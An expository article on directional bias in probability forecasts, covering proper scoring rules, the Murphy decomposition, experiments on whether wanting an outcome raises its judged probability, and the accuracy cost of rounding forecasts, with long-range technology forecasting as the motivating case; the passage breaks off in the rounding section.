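# Directional bias in probability judgements and the accuracy of long-range technology forecasts

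## What directional bias is and how forecast errors are measured

Directional bias is a systematic tendency for probability forecasts to be too high or too low. A probability forecast states the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Averaging many forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions but not a bias they share. Meteorologists and statisticians developed most of the tools for measuring this bias, and psychologists have long argued about its causes. It is a concern in forecasts of new technology, including artificial intelligence, because the forecasters often have a stake in the answer.

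A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was biased. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, have read the same papers on whether a commercial fusion plant will sell electricity by the end of 2040. Ana, who works on solar power and would rather fusion stayed in the laboratory, says 30%. Ben, who has wanted fusion power since school, says 60%. If the plant arrives, Ben will have given that outcome twice the probability Ana did, and if it doesn't, Ana will have given that outcome 70% to Ben's 40%. Neither difference is large enough to show who was biased. Even if Ana's 30% were correct, the plant would still arrive three times in ten. The true chance might also have been 45%, in which case both were wrong by the same amount, though the outcome would make one of them look more accurate.

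Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the same hundred unrelated technologies, with Ana saying 30% and Ben 60% every time. The number that arrive will almost always fall between about 21 and 39 if Ana's probabilities are right, and between about 50 and 70 if Ben's are. A count of 45 would suggest that Ana's forecasts were too low and Ben's too high. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) make the same point in general terms in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They write that separating systematic error from random error on one event is "difficult, arguably impossible", while a run of events lets an analyst estimate each. The technologies need to be unrelated because a hundred forecasts that all depend on one breakthrough provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

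### Two ways to score a forecast

The most common measure of forecast error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the fusion plant arrives, Ben scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and Ana scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If it does not, Ben scores 0.36 and Ana 0.09. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

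Brier (1950) introduced the score at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to adjust their forecasts just to improve their scores. His original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are double today's. He worked through ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.21.

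The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Ben scores 0.51 if the plant arrives and 0.92 if it does not; Ana scores 1.20 and 0.36. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write both scores as rewards, with higher values better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the recent literature reverses the sign so that lower is better, and the figures here do the same.

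Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly what she believes. The plain gap, without the square, would not be a proper score. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a gap of 0.42, but if she says 100% she expects a gap of only 0.30. This rule rewards exaggeration, and an auditor who used it would rank exaggerators highest. Gneiting and Raftery reject the equivalent rule for continuous forecasts, the linear score, for the same kind of failure. Brier wrote that, under his own score, a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

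### What a lean costs

Let the true chance of an event be *p*, and let the forecaster report *r* = *p* + *d*, where *d* is the shift. With probability *p* the event happens and she scores (1 − *r*)²; otherwise she scores *r*². Her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + *d*².

Even a forecaster who knew the true chance would have an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). A shift of *d* in either direction adds *d*², whatever the value of *p*. If the true chance of the fusion plant is 45%, Ana's and Ben's shifts each add 0.0225 to their expected scores. In Brier's rain data, it rained on 30% of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 20% every time would have scored 0.22. That is worse than the 30% forecaster's score by 0.01, the square of 0.1.

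The penalty is the square of the lean, so it is small for a lean of 5 percentage points (0.0025) and much larger for one of 30 (0.09). Rounding also shifts a probability. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that coarse rounding consistently reduced accuracy, though whether people round toward an answer they favour is a separate question.

Squaring also makes a modest lean hard to detect in the scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to each of a series of events that actually have a 50% chance of happening. Her average penalty is 0.01, but luck moves the penalty on any one event up or down by about 0.1. She would need about 400 independent events before the average penalty reached twice its standard error. Comparing her average forecast with the share of events that happened would reveal the same lean, with equally strong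 evidence, in about 100 events. An audit that looks for bias by ranking scores therefore loses much of its statistical power.

Under the logarithmic score the expected cost of reporting *r* when the truth is *p* is

*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)),

a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small shifts it is close to *d*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), so the same *d* costs more as *p* nears either end of the scale. Compare two forecasters who each lean 9 points low. One says 41% when the truth is 50%, and her expected logarithmic loss is 0.016. The other says 1% when the truth is 10%, and his is 0.144, nearly nine times as much. In Brier terms both pay 0.0081. At the very end the logarithmic loss has no ceiling: anyone who says 0% and sees the event happen scores infinity, against a Brier score of 1.

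Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference in terms of decisions. People may act on a forecast at different thresholds, with one insuring against a flood at a 2% chance and another only at 50%. A proper score amounts to a weighted sum of the harm at all such thresholds *q*. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 10% misleads the people whose thresholds lie between those two values, where the logarithmic score puts heavy weight.

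There is no agreement on whether the Brier (quadratic) score or the logarithmic score is better. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* favours the logarithmic score, finding that the Brier score does comparatively poorly at ranking forecasters once outcomes are known. But under the logarithmic score, one confident miss can outweigh years of sensible forecasts. Reporting both seems sensible when some forecasts are near 0 or 100%, as they tend to be for speculative technology.

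### Calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions

Over a set of forecasts the average Brier score splits into parts with different meanings. Murphy proposed the split in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Put all the forecasts that used the same number into one group. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

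Miscalibration is the squared gap between the probability stated for each group of events and the share of those events that happened, averaged across groups with weights proportional to their size. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, which forecasters cannot change. Meteorologists call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".

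Suppose Cora gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to five others, of which one happens. Her miscalibration is zero because the events in each group happened as often as she said they would. Half of all the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.25. The share that happened in each group differs from the overall share by 0.3, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09, and her score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A colleague who gives 50% to all ten events is just as well calibrated but has zero discrimination, and so scores 0.25. Brier had already noticed a similar distinction in 85 rain forecasts, where stated and observed chances seemed to be related but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

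The uncertainty term can make it misleading to compare the scores of forecasters who answered different questions. On a set of long shots where one event in ten happens, a person who says 10% every time scores 0.09, far better than Cora, despite showing no discrimination. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

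Miscalibration may be the lesser fault because, as Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistician can always correct it afterwards, whereas no such correction improves discrimination. A forecaster with sharp discrimination and a steady lean of 15 points is therefore valuable once somebody has measured the lean. For a forecast with a horizon (the time until anyone can judge it) of thirty years, that measurement may come too late to be useful.

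### Lean, overconfidence and noise on the same ten events

Three more forecasters predict Cora's ten events. Lena leans toward "yes" and adds 15 points to each of Cora's probabilities. Otto is overconfident and puts his probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, whether he favours "yes" or "no". Nora is noisy, and on eight of the ten events her probability is 15 points above or below Cora's for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

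| Event | Happened? | Lena (leans) | Otto (overconfident) | Nora (noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| 3 | yes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | yes | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| 5 | no | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 6 | yes | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| 7 | no | 35% | 5% | 35% |
| 8 | no | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | no | 35% | 5% | 35% |
| 10 | no | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 50% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
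| Brier score | | 0.1825 | 0.1825 | 0.178 |

Lena and Otto have identical scores. They also have the same miscalibration in Murphy's split, 0.0225, because squaring the gap removes its sign. The row of averages shows how they differ. Lena's forecasts average 65% for events that happened half the time, while Otto's average 50% because his forecasts were too high for the likely events and too low for the unlikely ones, and the two errors cancel.

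This test works only if "yes" means the same thing throughout. An enthusiast who answers "Will fusion arrive by 2040?" and "Will fusion still be unavailable in 2040?" will tend to overestimate the first probability and underestimate the second, and averaging the two errors will hide the bias. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a study of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) oriented every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Bias then meant expecting too much or too little change.

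Variation in a person's forecasts can come from information as well as noise. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, where the task is to forecast the probability of two heads. Someone who has seen the first toss will say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. These forecasts average 25%, the correct base rate, and their variation comes from information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also says 0% or 50% and averages 25%, but the variation is pure noise. Someone who sees the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0% or 60%. These forecasts average 30%, above the base rate, so they are biased.

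On a calibration plot, which sets stated chances against observed frequencies, bias moves the points up or down and noise tilts the line through them. The tilt often looks just like overconfidence, but averaging forecasts can reveal noise because opposite errors cancel. Averaging Nora's forecast with that of a colleague who errs in the opposite direction on the same eight events gives Cora's forecast, which scores 0.16. Averaging Lena's forecast with that of someone who shares her bias changes nothing.

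If *n* forecasters share a bias *b* and each adds independent noise with variance *s*², these errors add *b*² + *s*²/*n* to the expected squared error of their average. With both *b* and *s* at 15 percentage points, the addition is 0.045 for one forecaster, 0.025 for nine, and slightly more than 0.0225 for a thousand. A survey of several hundred experts in one field can therefore have a very stable average that is still wrong in one direction. When Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining the tournament forecasts, simple averaging improved accuracy "almost entirely by reducing noise". Averages also end up too close to 50%, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so noise pushes very high ones down and very low ones up.

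### Where a lean comes from

Lena's 15-point lean could have at least four causes, and the table would look the same under each. She may want the events to happen, in which case the lean is desirability bias (wishful thinking). She may be defending a public prediction she made years ago, though she no longer cares much about the outcome. She may gain money or status from giving one answer. Or she may have drawn a fair conclusion from an overoptimistic review article that everyone else in her field also read.

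Unlike the other influences, money may change Lena's forecasts without changing her beliefs. A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score. If a client pays for good news, Lena can privately believe 50% and write 65%. An auditor who has only the written record will see a lean in her forecasts, even though no error of judgement caused it.

Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, is the standard account of how wanting an answer could alter a sincere belief. She separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. In the experiments she reviews, researchers set up accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid being wrong, without making any one conclusion more attractive. For example, they told people that they would have to justify their judgements.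 People given accuracy goals generally took more care and showed less anchoring (sticking too close to a starting number) when they judged probabilities. But in one study, the extra care made people more likely to moderate a prediction in response to irrelevant facts.

People with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules to argue for the conclusion they want, and do not notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda gives the example of a student who wants to believe she will do well academically and recalls more of her successes than her failures. But people still need a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot build one, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. If that is right, directional bias should be larger where the evidence is thin enough to support either side, as it is for most questions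 about technology decades away.

Kunda also records the objection that most damaged earlier work of this kind. Critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning had a "cold" explanation, namely that people reached flattering conclusions because these fitted what they already believed.

The same objection applies to forecasts that turn out too hopeful. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) lists several ways people can be over-optimistic without wishful thinking. People can underestimate their risk of a disease because they don't know the risk factors. A gambler can expect the roulette ball to land on his number because he thinks the number is due. A forecaster with some control over the result, such as a founder predicting her own product's launch, may be counting on her own effort. Krizan and Windschitl set such cases aside as a different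 problem.

Supporters of political candidates and sports teams reliably expect their side to win, but this doesn't show that their preference causes the expectation. People may come to support whoever looks likely to win. The same information may also affect both preference and expectation, as when a voter learns that a candidate is thoughtful, likes her more and rates her chances higher. Similarly, Ben may have gone into fusion because he had good reason to think it would work, which would also explain his 60%. Wanting an outcome can also lower a person's forecast of it, since some people brace for disappointment and others fear that voicing hope will jinx the result. Krizan and Windschitl conclude that the best test of whether wanting an outcome raises its judged probability is an experiment in which the researcher decides what each person has to gain.

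## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome raises its judged probability

People strongly tend to expect the side they support to win. In 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters thought he would win the presidential election, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters thought Hoover would. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, reports similar results from later surveys. Over three decades of American presidential races, the correlation between how people meant to vote and whom they expected to win ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. In a study of more than 1,000 soccer fans, 93% predicted a win for their own team. Professional investment managers also tend to expect the outcomes they prefer.

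Shared information alone could produce a correlation like this. Suppose 100 voters have read a favourable profile of a candidate and 100 have not. The readers all give him a 70% chance of winning, and 80 of them support him. The non-readers all give him 50%, and 40 of them support him. His supporters then put his chances at 63% on average and everyone else puts them at 55%, although no voter's forecast depends on whom she supports. An analyst who knew who had read the profile would find no difference between the forecasts of supporters and non-supporters within each group, but nobody has a full record of what voters have read. Sports fans pose the same problem, because they often know more about their own team than about its rivals.

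Assigning the preference at random solves this. Suppose a researcher recruits 200 engineers and tosses a coin for each one. Those who get heads will be paid $1,000 if a commercial fusion plant is selling electricity by the end of 2040, and those who get tails will be paid $1,000 if no plant is. The toss is unrelated to what the engineers have read or where they work, so on average the two groups have much the same evidence. If one group's forecasts average 48% and the other's 42%, and the gap is too large to be chance, the money caused it. The engineers must also have no influence over the outcome, because otherwise their own efforts could justify a higher forecast.

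### The marked-card experiment

Marks devised the standard experiment of this kind in 1951, with children. She showed each child pairs of card packs and told the child that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the cards were pictures. In one pack of each pair, a picture card won a point, and in the other it lost a point. Before each draw, the child predicted whether the card would be a picture. When 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected a picture if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

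Critics doubted that these answers showed what people really expected. Rotter objected in 1954 that participants had no need to separate their expectations from their wishes. The experimenter also knew which cards were desirable and asked for each prediction aloud, so the experimenter's tone could have influenced the answer. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, designed a version of the experiment that met both objections.

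Fifteen students each started with $3 and went through 30 decks of ten cards. Each deck contained two kinds of card, marked, for example, Y and Z. For each deck, a computer screen showed the student whether she would win $1, lose $1 or neither if a Z was drawn. Drawing a Y had no effect on her money. The experimenter, who could not see the screen, then announced how many of the ten cards were Zs, which was always between three and seven. The student clicked on Y or Z to predict which would be drawn, and earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. The experimenter then drew a card and put it aside face down, so the student saw no results until the end.

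A student's prediction could not change the card, so to have the best chance of earning the 25 cents, she should have ignored the dollar and predicted the more common mark every time. Instead, students predicted the Z on 69% of decks when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it made no difference and 38% when it would lose them one. The gap was widest with five cards of each kind, where the three figures were 90%, 60% and 23%. Predicting a Z from such a deck did not lower a student's chance of earning the 25 cents, because both marks were equally likely. But with only four Zs, students still predicted a Z 47% of the time when it would win a dollar and 17% when it would lose one. Each of those predictions cut their chance of earning the 25 cents from 60% to 40%.

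Even so, a student who predicts a Z from that deck may know that its chance is 40%. To test whether wanting the card changes its judged probability, an experimenter has to ask for the probability rather than a prediction.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

Krizan and Windschitl searched for every experiment in which researchers varied what people stood to gain from an event outside their control. Apart from four betting studies, they found 30 experiments and could combine results from 26 groups of participants. They separated chance events, such as card draws, from natural ones, such as contests and stock prices. They also separated yes/no predictions from likelihood judgements, which include numerical probabilities and ratings of confidence.

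| | Yes/no predictions | Likelihood judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance events | Odds ratio 2.26 (95% interval 1.89 to 2.71); 12 groups, 841 people | *g* = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12); 9 groups, 286 people |
| Natural events | No experiments found | *g* = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31); 5 groups, 409 people |

The odds ratio compares the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it with the odds when they do not, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. With a ratio of 2.26, if 50% of people predict an outcome when they do not want it, 69% predict it when they do. Rewarding people for accuracy or urging them to be accurate made little difference. The ratio was 2.09 in studies that did so and 2.31 in the rest, though there were too few studies to rule out an effect. *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If people's probability estimates have a standard deviation of 15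 percentage points, a *g* of 0.20 is a difference of 3 points.

For chance events, wanting an outcome strongly affected what people predicted but had almost no average effect on how likely they judged it to be. However, as Bar-Hillel and Budescu pointed out in 1995, a participant who has just heard that four of the ten cards are Zs can repeat "40%". This limits what the near-zero result can show about questions where participants aren't told the probability.

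The separate effects behind the average also varied a good deal, and half ran toward pessimism. In one experiment, hungry participants were more confident than others of drawing a card that would win them a hamburger. But in two of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's experiments, people gave somewhat lower probabilities to random draws that would pay them. Slovic found in 1966 that some people consistently overestimated the chance that a bag held the contents that would earn them money, while others consistently underestimated it. An average near zero can therefore occur even when individuals are biased, if their biases run in opposite directions.

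Likelihood judgements about natural events are the closest to long-range technology forecasts, and they gave the least consistent results. The five effect sizes ranged from −0.21 to 1.30. The method used to combine them assumes that every experiment measured the same underlying effect, which is implausible given such a wide range. The interval of 0.08 to 0.31 is therefore too narrow to predict what another experiment would find. The average also omits two experiments by Bar-Hillel and Budescu because their report gave too little detail to calculate an effect size. Neither experiment found a significant effect.

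In two experiments, Price divided people into two arbitrary teams for a darts game and asked them for the probability that a thrower from their own team would beat one from the other. The two teams' answers differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the experiments gave effects of 1.30 and 0.67. Klein offered people a $15 prize if a particular contestant won a ten-round game of estimating numbers of dots. People with no evidence about the players did not lean toward the contestant who would win them the prize. Only those who had learned that the player they were judging had won the opening round did. This fits Kunda's view that people need some evidence to justify the conclusion they want.

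In another experiment, Krizan and Windschitl paid participants more if a teammate won a trivia contest. Participants were too optimistic about the teammate's chances on easy subjects such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music. Overall, their judgements weren't biased in either direction. They may have thought mostly about how well their teammate would do and forgotten that the opponent faced the same questions. If so, a test with only easy subjects would have looked like good evidence of wishful thinking.

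Bar-Hillel and Budescu came closest to a real forecasting problem. They offered some participants a ticket for a $75 lottery if the Dow Jones index moved by at least 20 points in a week, and offered others a ticket if it did not. The offer had no detectable effect on the probabilities participants gave. The researchers had also promised $20 to the participant whose judgements came closest to an expert's, and participants' comments suggested that this reward might have suppressed a bias.

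Some of the four betting studies found larger bets on wanted cards. However, someone who bets on a card that will cost her money is betting against herself, which people may dislike regardless of how likely they think the card is. Krizan and Windschitl therefore treat the bets as ambiguous evidence of what people believe.

### Biased guessing

Windschitl and colleagues proposed that people judge the chances realistically, but when they have to predict an outcome and the choice feels arbitrary, they name the one they want. They called this biased guessing and compared it with two other explanations. Wanting a card might make "four out of ten" seem like a bigger chance than it is, or it might lower the amount of evidence a person needs before predicting that card. The experiment with fifteen students had already shown that the effect did not depend on cues from the experimenter, and four more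 experiments tested the remaining explanations.

One of these experiments replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Participants earned 25 cents for a correct answer. They might also win a dollar if the true answer was the whale, whichever answer they chose. People usually know something about whales and lions, so their answers seldom feel like pure guesses. Participants chose an answer 58% of the time when they would win a dollar if it was true and 52% of the time when they would lose a dollar, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the card version, the figures were 67% and 41%. If wanting an outcome distorted how people weighed evidence, the effect should have been at least as large with trivia, because half-remembered facts are easier to reinterpret than a count of cards.

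The researchers then added twelve questions that were almost impossible to answer, such as whether Paris set up its first police force in 1667 or 1676. A lean did appear on these questions, with figures of 48% and 31%. This is weaker evidence for the guessing explanation than it seems, because the lean was not significantly larger than on the older questions.

The next experiment is the most useful for judging probability forecasts. Some participants named the card they thought the experimenter had drawn, and others moved a marker along a scale from "definitely" one mark to "definitely" the other. Among those who named a card, the dollar shifted the share choosing a given mark from 38% to 72%. Among those who used the scale, the average moved only from 47.8% to 52.8%. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but only 24 people used the scale, so the experiment cannot rule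 out a small bias. If real, the bias was about 2.5 points in each direction, which would add roughly 0.0006 to a Brier score.

Finally, 44 students gave two answers for every deck, a statistical assessment and a hunch. With five cards of each kind, the assessments averaged 50% whatever the card was worth. The hunches averaged 61% when the card would win a dollar, 51% when it was worth nothing and 53% when it would lose a dollar. People may therefore give a biased estimate when asked for a hunch, even though they can give an unbiased one when asked for an assessment.

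### Contests and races

Participants in all the card experiments knew the odds. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues studied events without stated odds. They used a coin toss to assign each of 269 students to a red or a white college basketball team, and promised the student a candy bar if that team won. The students then watched about six minutes of a game between the two teams. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by a point. Half the students were asked which team would win, and 75% of them named their assigned team. The other half were asked which team was more likely to win, and 49% named their assigned team.

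Both groups chose between the same two teams, so the difference could not come from the response scales, as the original guessing explanation had assumed. Park and colleagues attributed the effect to how people interpret each question. In a scenario where a coworker asked about an upcoming football game, people saw "Which team will win?" as somewhat more of a request for a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?"

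A second experiment did find a bias in judgements of likelihood. The researchers assigned students to one of two athletes, Hobie and Cody, in an obstacle race that Hobie had led throughout. Students asked to predict the winner picked their own athlete 82% of the time. Those asked who was more likely to win did so 68% of the time, or 65% when they could also indicate how much more likely. All three figures are well above the 50% expected if the assignment had no influence. The wording of the question made a difference only among students assigned to Cody, who was behind. Of these students, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% said he was more likely to win.

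After answering the main question, students in both studies also gave numerical probabilities. These favoured the assigned athlete in the race but did not significantly favour the assigned team in the basketball game. Because the students had already committed to an answer, some of the effect in the race could come from a wish to be consistent. The two studies leave it uncertain whether wanting an outcome changes the numerical probability people give it when they haven't been told the odds.

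Windschitl, Miller and colleagues examined another part of the guessing explanation in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, like the next card from a shuffled deck. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something one could in principle find out, such as which of two toy cars is built to run faster. If people lean toward the outcome they want because chance makes a guess feel acceptable, the lean should grow with the amount of chance.

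Fifty-three students inspected pairs of toy cars and predicted which would win a race down a sloping board. Each student was randomly assigned to a team and earned points toward a snack when its cars won. When the two cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time, and students on the blue team did so 43% of the time. When the yellow car looked faster, the figures were 85% and 83%. Scattering bumps and posts over the course made the results much less predictable, and the students noticed, but it had no significant effect on how much they favoured their own team.

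Another 256 people, recruited online, saw two grids of coloured squares for four seconds and predicted which held more of a given colour. Each person was on the team of one of two robots and had to do a spelling task if that robot lost. In one version, the winner depended on the full grids, so an exact count would have identified it. People still predicted that a robot would win about 13 percentage points more often when they were on its team. In the other version, a random draw decided which eighth of each grid would count, and the difference was about 20 points.

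The trivia experiments had suggested that people's predictions favour the outcome they want only when chance is involved or when they have no evidence. The experiments with toy cars and robots showed that the bias occurred more broadly, whenever the evidence was closely balanced, whether or not chance played much of a part. Across all the studies the bias was large, at 1.11 standard deviations. However, participants in the main experiments made yes/no predictions, so the results do not establish whether numerical probabilities are biased in the same way.

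### Attention, excitement and fear

Assigning a stake at random rules out differences in knowledge, but it draws attention to an outcome as well as creating a wish for it. In experiments on soccer's World Cup, published in 2008, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. Those people rated the team's chances higher than did people whose money depended on its opponent winning. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers offered no money but told people that one team was the focus of the study. People also rated that team's chances higher. The researchers concluded that the team's salience, without wishful thinking, might explain the earlier result.

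Vosgerau suggested in 2010 that having a stake in an outcome excites people, and that they mistake this excitement for a sign that the outcome is likely. This would raise the judged probability of dreaded outcomes as well as welcome ones, so a person frightened of a new technology might expect it to arrive sooner than it will. De Molière and Harris repeated the original experiments in 2016 and ran new ones, but found no support for the idea.

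Wanting an outcome could bias belief through selective recall, since a person who wants it may remember more reasons to expect it. A card draw offers little to remember, which might be why people's wishes hardly change the probabilities they give for card draws. In Klein's dot-estimation game, a bias appeared only after people had seen some evidence, which is consistent with this explanation.

Bracing for disappointment lowers people's estimates of the outcomes they want, which counteracts wishful thinking. Shepperd and colleagues found in 1996 that students lowered their estimates of their own exam results as the time to receive them approached. Bracing would therefore hide wishful thinking most in experiments where people learn the outcome within the hour.

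Fear can also make people less likely to recognise a threat. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, published in 2024, Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which signalled a possible electric shock or loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify these patterns correctly, especially when they were hard to make out. Rewards for accuracy helped only where more effort could make the pattern clearer. The bias disappeared when the patterns signalled possible monetary gains. These results are some of the best evidence that a motive can distort a belief, but participants were judging something already in front of them, and the threat was immediate.

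### Learning from good and bad news

Wishful thinking might also build up over time, if people accept good news more readily than bad. In a 2011 study by Sharot, Korn and Dolan, people estimated their own risk of misfortunes such as cancer, were told the average risk, and then estimated their own risk again. They moved further toward the average when it was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

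Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that an unbiased person can produce this pattern. Suppose a woman believes that the average risk of an illness is 30% and that her own risk is half the average, so she estimates it at 15%. The researcher tells her that the average is 20%. The standard analysis counts this as bad news because 20% is higher than her 15%. But the average is lower than she had thought, so she should cut her own estimate to 10%. The analysis then treats her as having lowered her estimate in response to bad news, when she should have raised it. If people who think their risk is below average outnumber those who think it is above average, cases like hers make the whole group appear to resist bad news.

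Shah and colleagues used simulations to show how easily the method produces such artefacts, and found no optimistic updating in five experiments of their own. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the effect had survived three further tests. In 2022, Burton and colleagues published results from the same task using neutral events, which people neither hoped for nor feared. They still found unequal updating, which wishful thinking could not have caused. Unequal updating therefore remains weak evidence that forecasters learn selectively from good news, at least until researchers have a method that does not produce false signs of bias.

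### From the laboratory to a distant technology

A 60% chance of commercial fusion power by 2040 is a likelihood judgement about a natural event, and the experiments' results agree least on judgements of this kind. In the darts game, being on opposite teams moved players' probabilities 3 to 10 percentage points apart. Ana puts the chance of fusion at 30% and Ben puts it at 60%, a gap of 30 points. If their wishes affected them about as much as team membership affected the dart players, most of that gap must come from something else, such as what each has read or stands to gain from giving that forecast.

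Several features of long-range forecasting could make the bias larger than this. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their hopes when they know that someone will check the forecast, and nobody can fully check a forecast about 2040 for many years. Forecasters also have less reason to brace for disappointment. The evidence is often thin, and no one can tell them the odds. An engineer who has spent her career on fusion surely cares more about the outcome than a student cares about a candy bar, though Windschitl and colleagues leave open whether a stronger wish would produce a larger bias.

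It is also unclear how far results from undergraduates answering within minutes apply to someone who works on a forecast for weeks. The extra time lets forecasters notice and correct their own bias, but it also lets them collect arguments for the answer they want. Experiments cannot randomly assign hopes that people develop over a career, so anyone auditing real forecasters has to measure what they want and account for what they know.

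The experiments give a firm reason to treat a prediction such as "fusion will arrive by 2040" differently from a stated probability. People's hopes influence their answers more when they are asked what will happen than when they are asked how likely it is, so the prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster puts the chance above 50%. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Milkov that found the same gap among oil-industry experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed after putting its chance of success below 30%.

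## Rounding, coarse scales and vague words

An engineer who puts the chance of commercial fusion by 2040 at about 45% can write 45%, round it to 40% or 50%, or say that fusion is "quite possible". Rounding in either direction loses some accuracy, and it would also bias forecasts if people tended to round toward the answer they prefer. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy on nearly 900,000 forecasts. There is much less evidence on whether people favour the answer they prefer, and it comes from words and ranges instead of single numbers.

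### What rounding cost in a forecasting tournament

Friedman and colleagues measured the loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. They gave their answers as percentages.

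Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy the forecasters would have lost by using the vaguer language of intelligence reports. The phrase "we assess that" conveys little more than that something is probably true, which divides the probability scale into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, and official lists of terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" make seven. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, so with three bins everything above 67% became 83.3%. If a forecast fell on a boundary, they chose the direction at random. They compared each group's Brier score on each question before and after rounding. This gave at most 380 data points instead of 888,328, but it avoided treating many related forecasts as separate evidence.

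The table shows how much worse the scores became. Each cell gives the mean increase across questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in a tournament year.

| Forecasters | Mean score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) |
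| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |

The 562% is an average of percentage changes, not the rise in the superforecasters' average score. A rise that large would take their average from 0.093 to about 0.62, but with two bins the worst possible score on any event is 0.75², or 0.56. Percentage changes can be very large on easy questions. A superforecaster who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Moving her forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. A few questions like this raise the mean far above the median, so the median is the better guide to a typical question.

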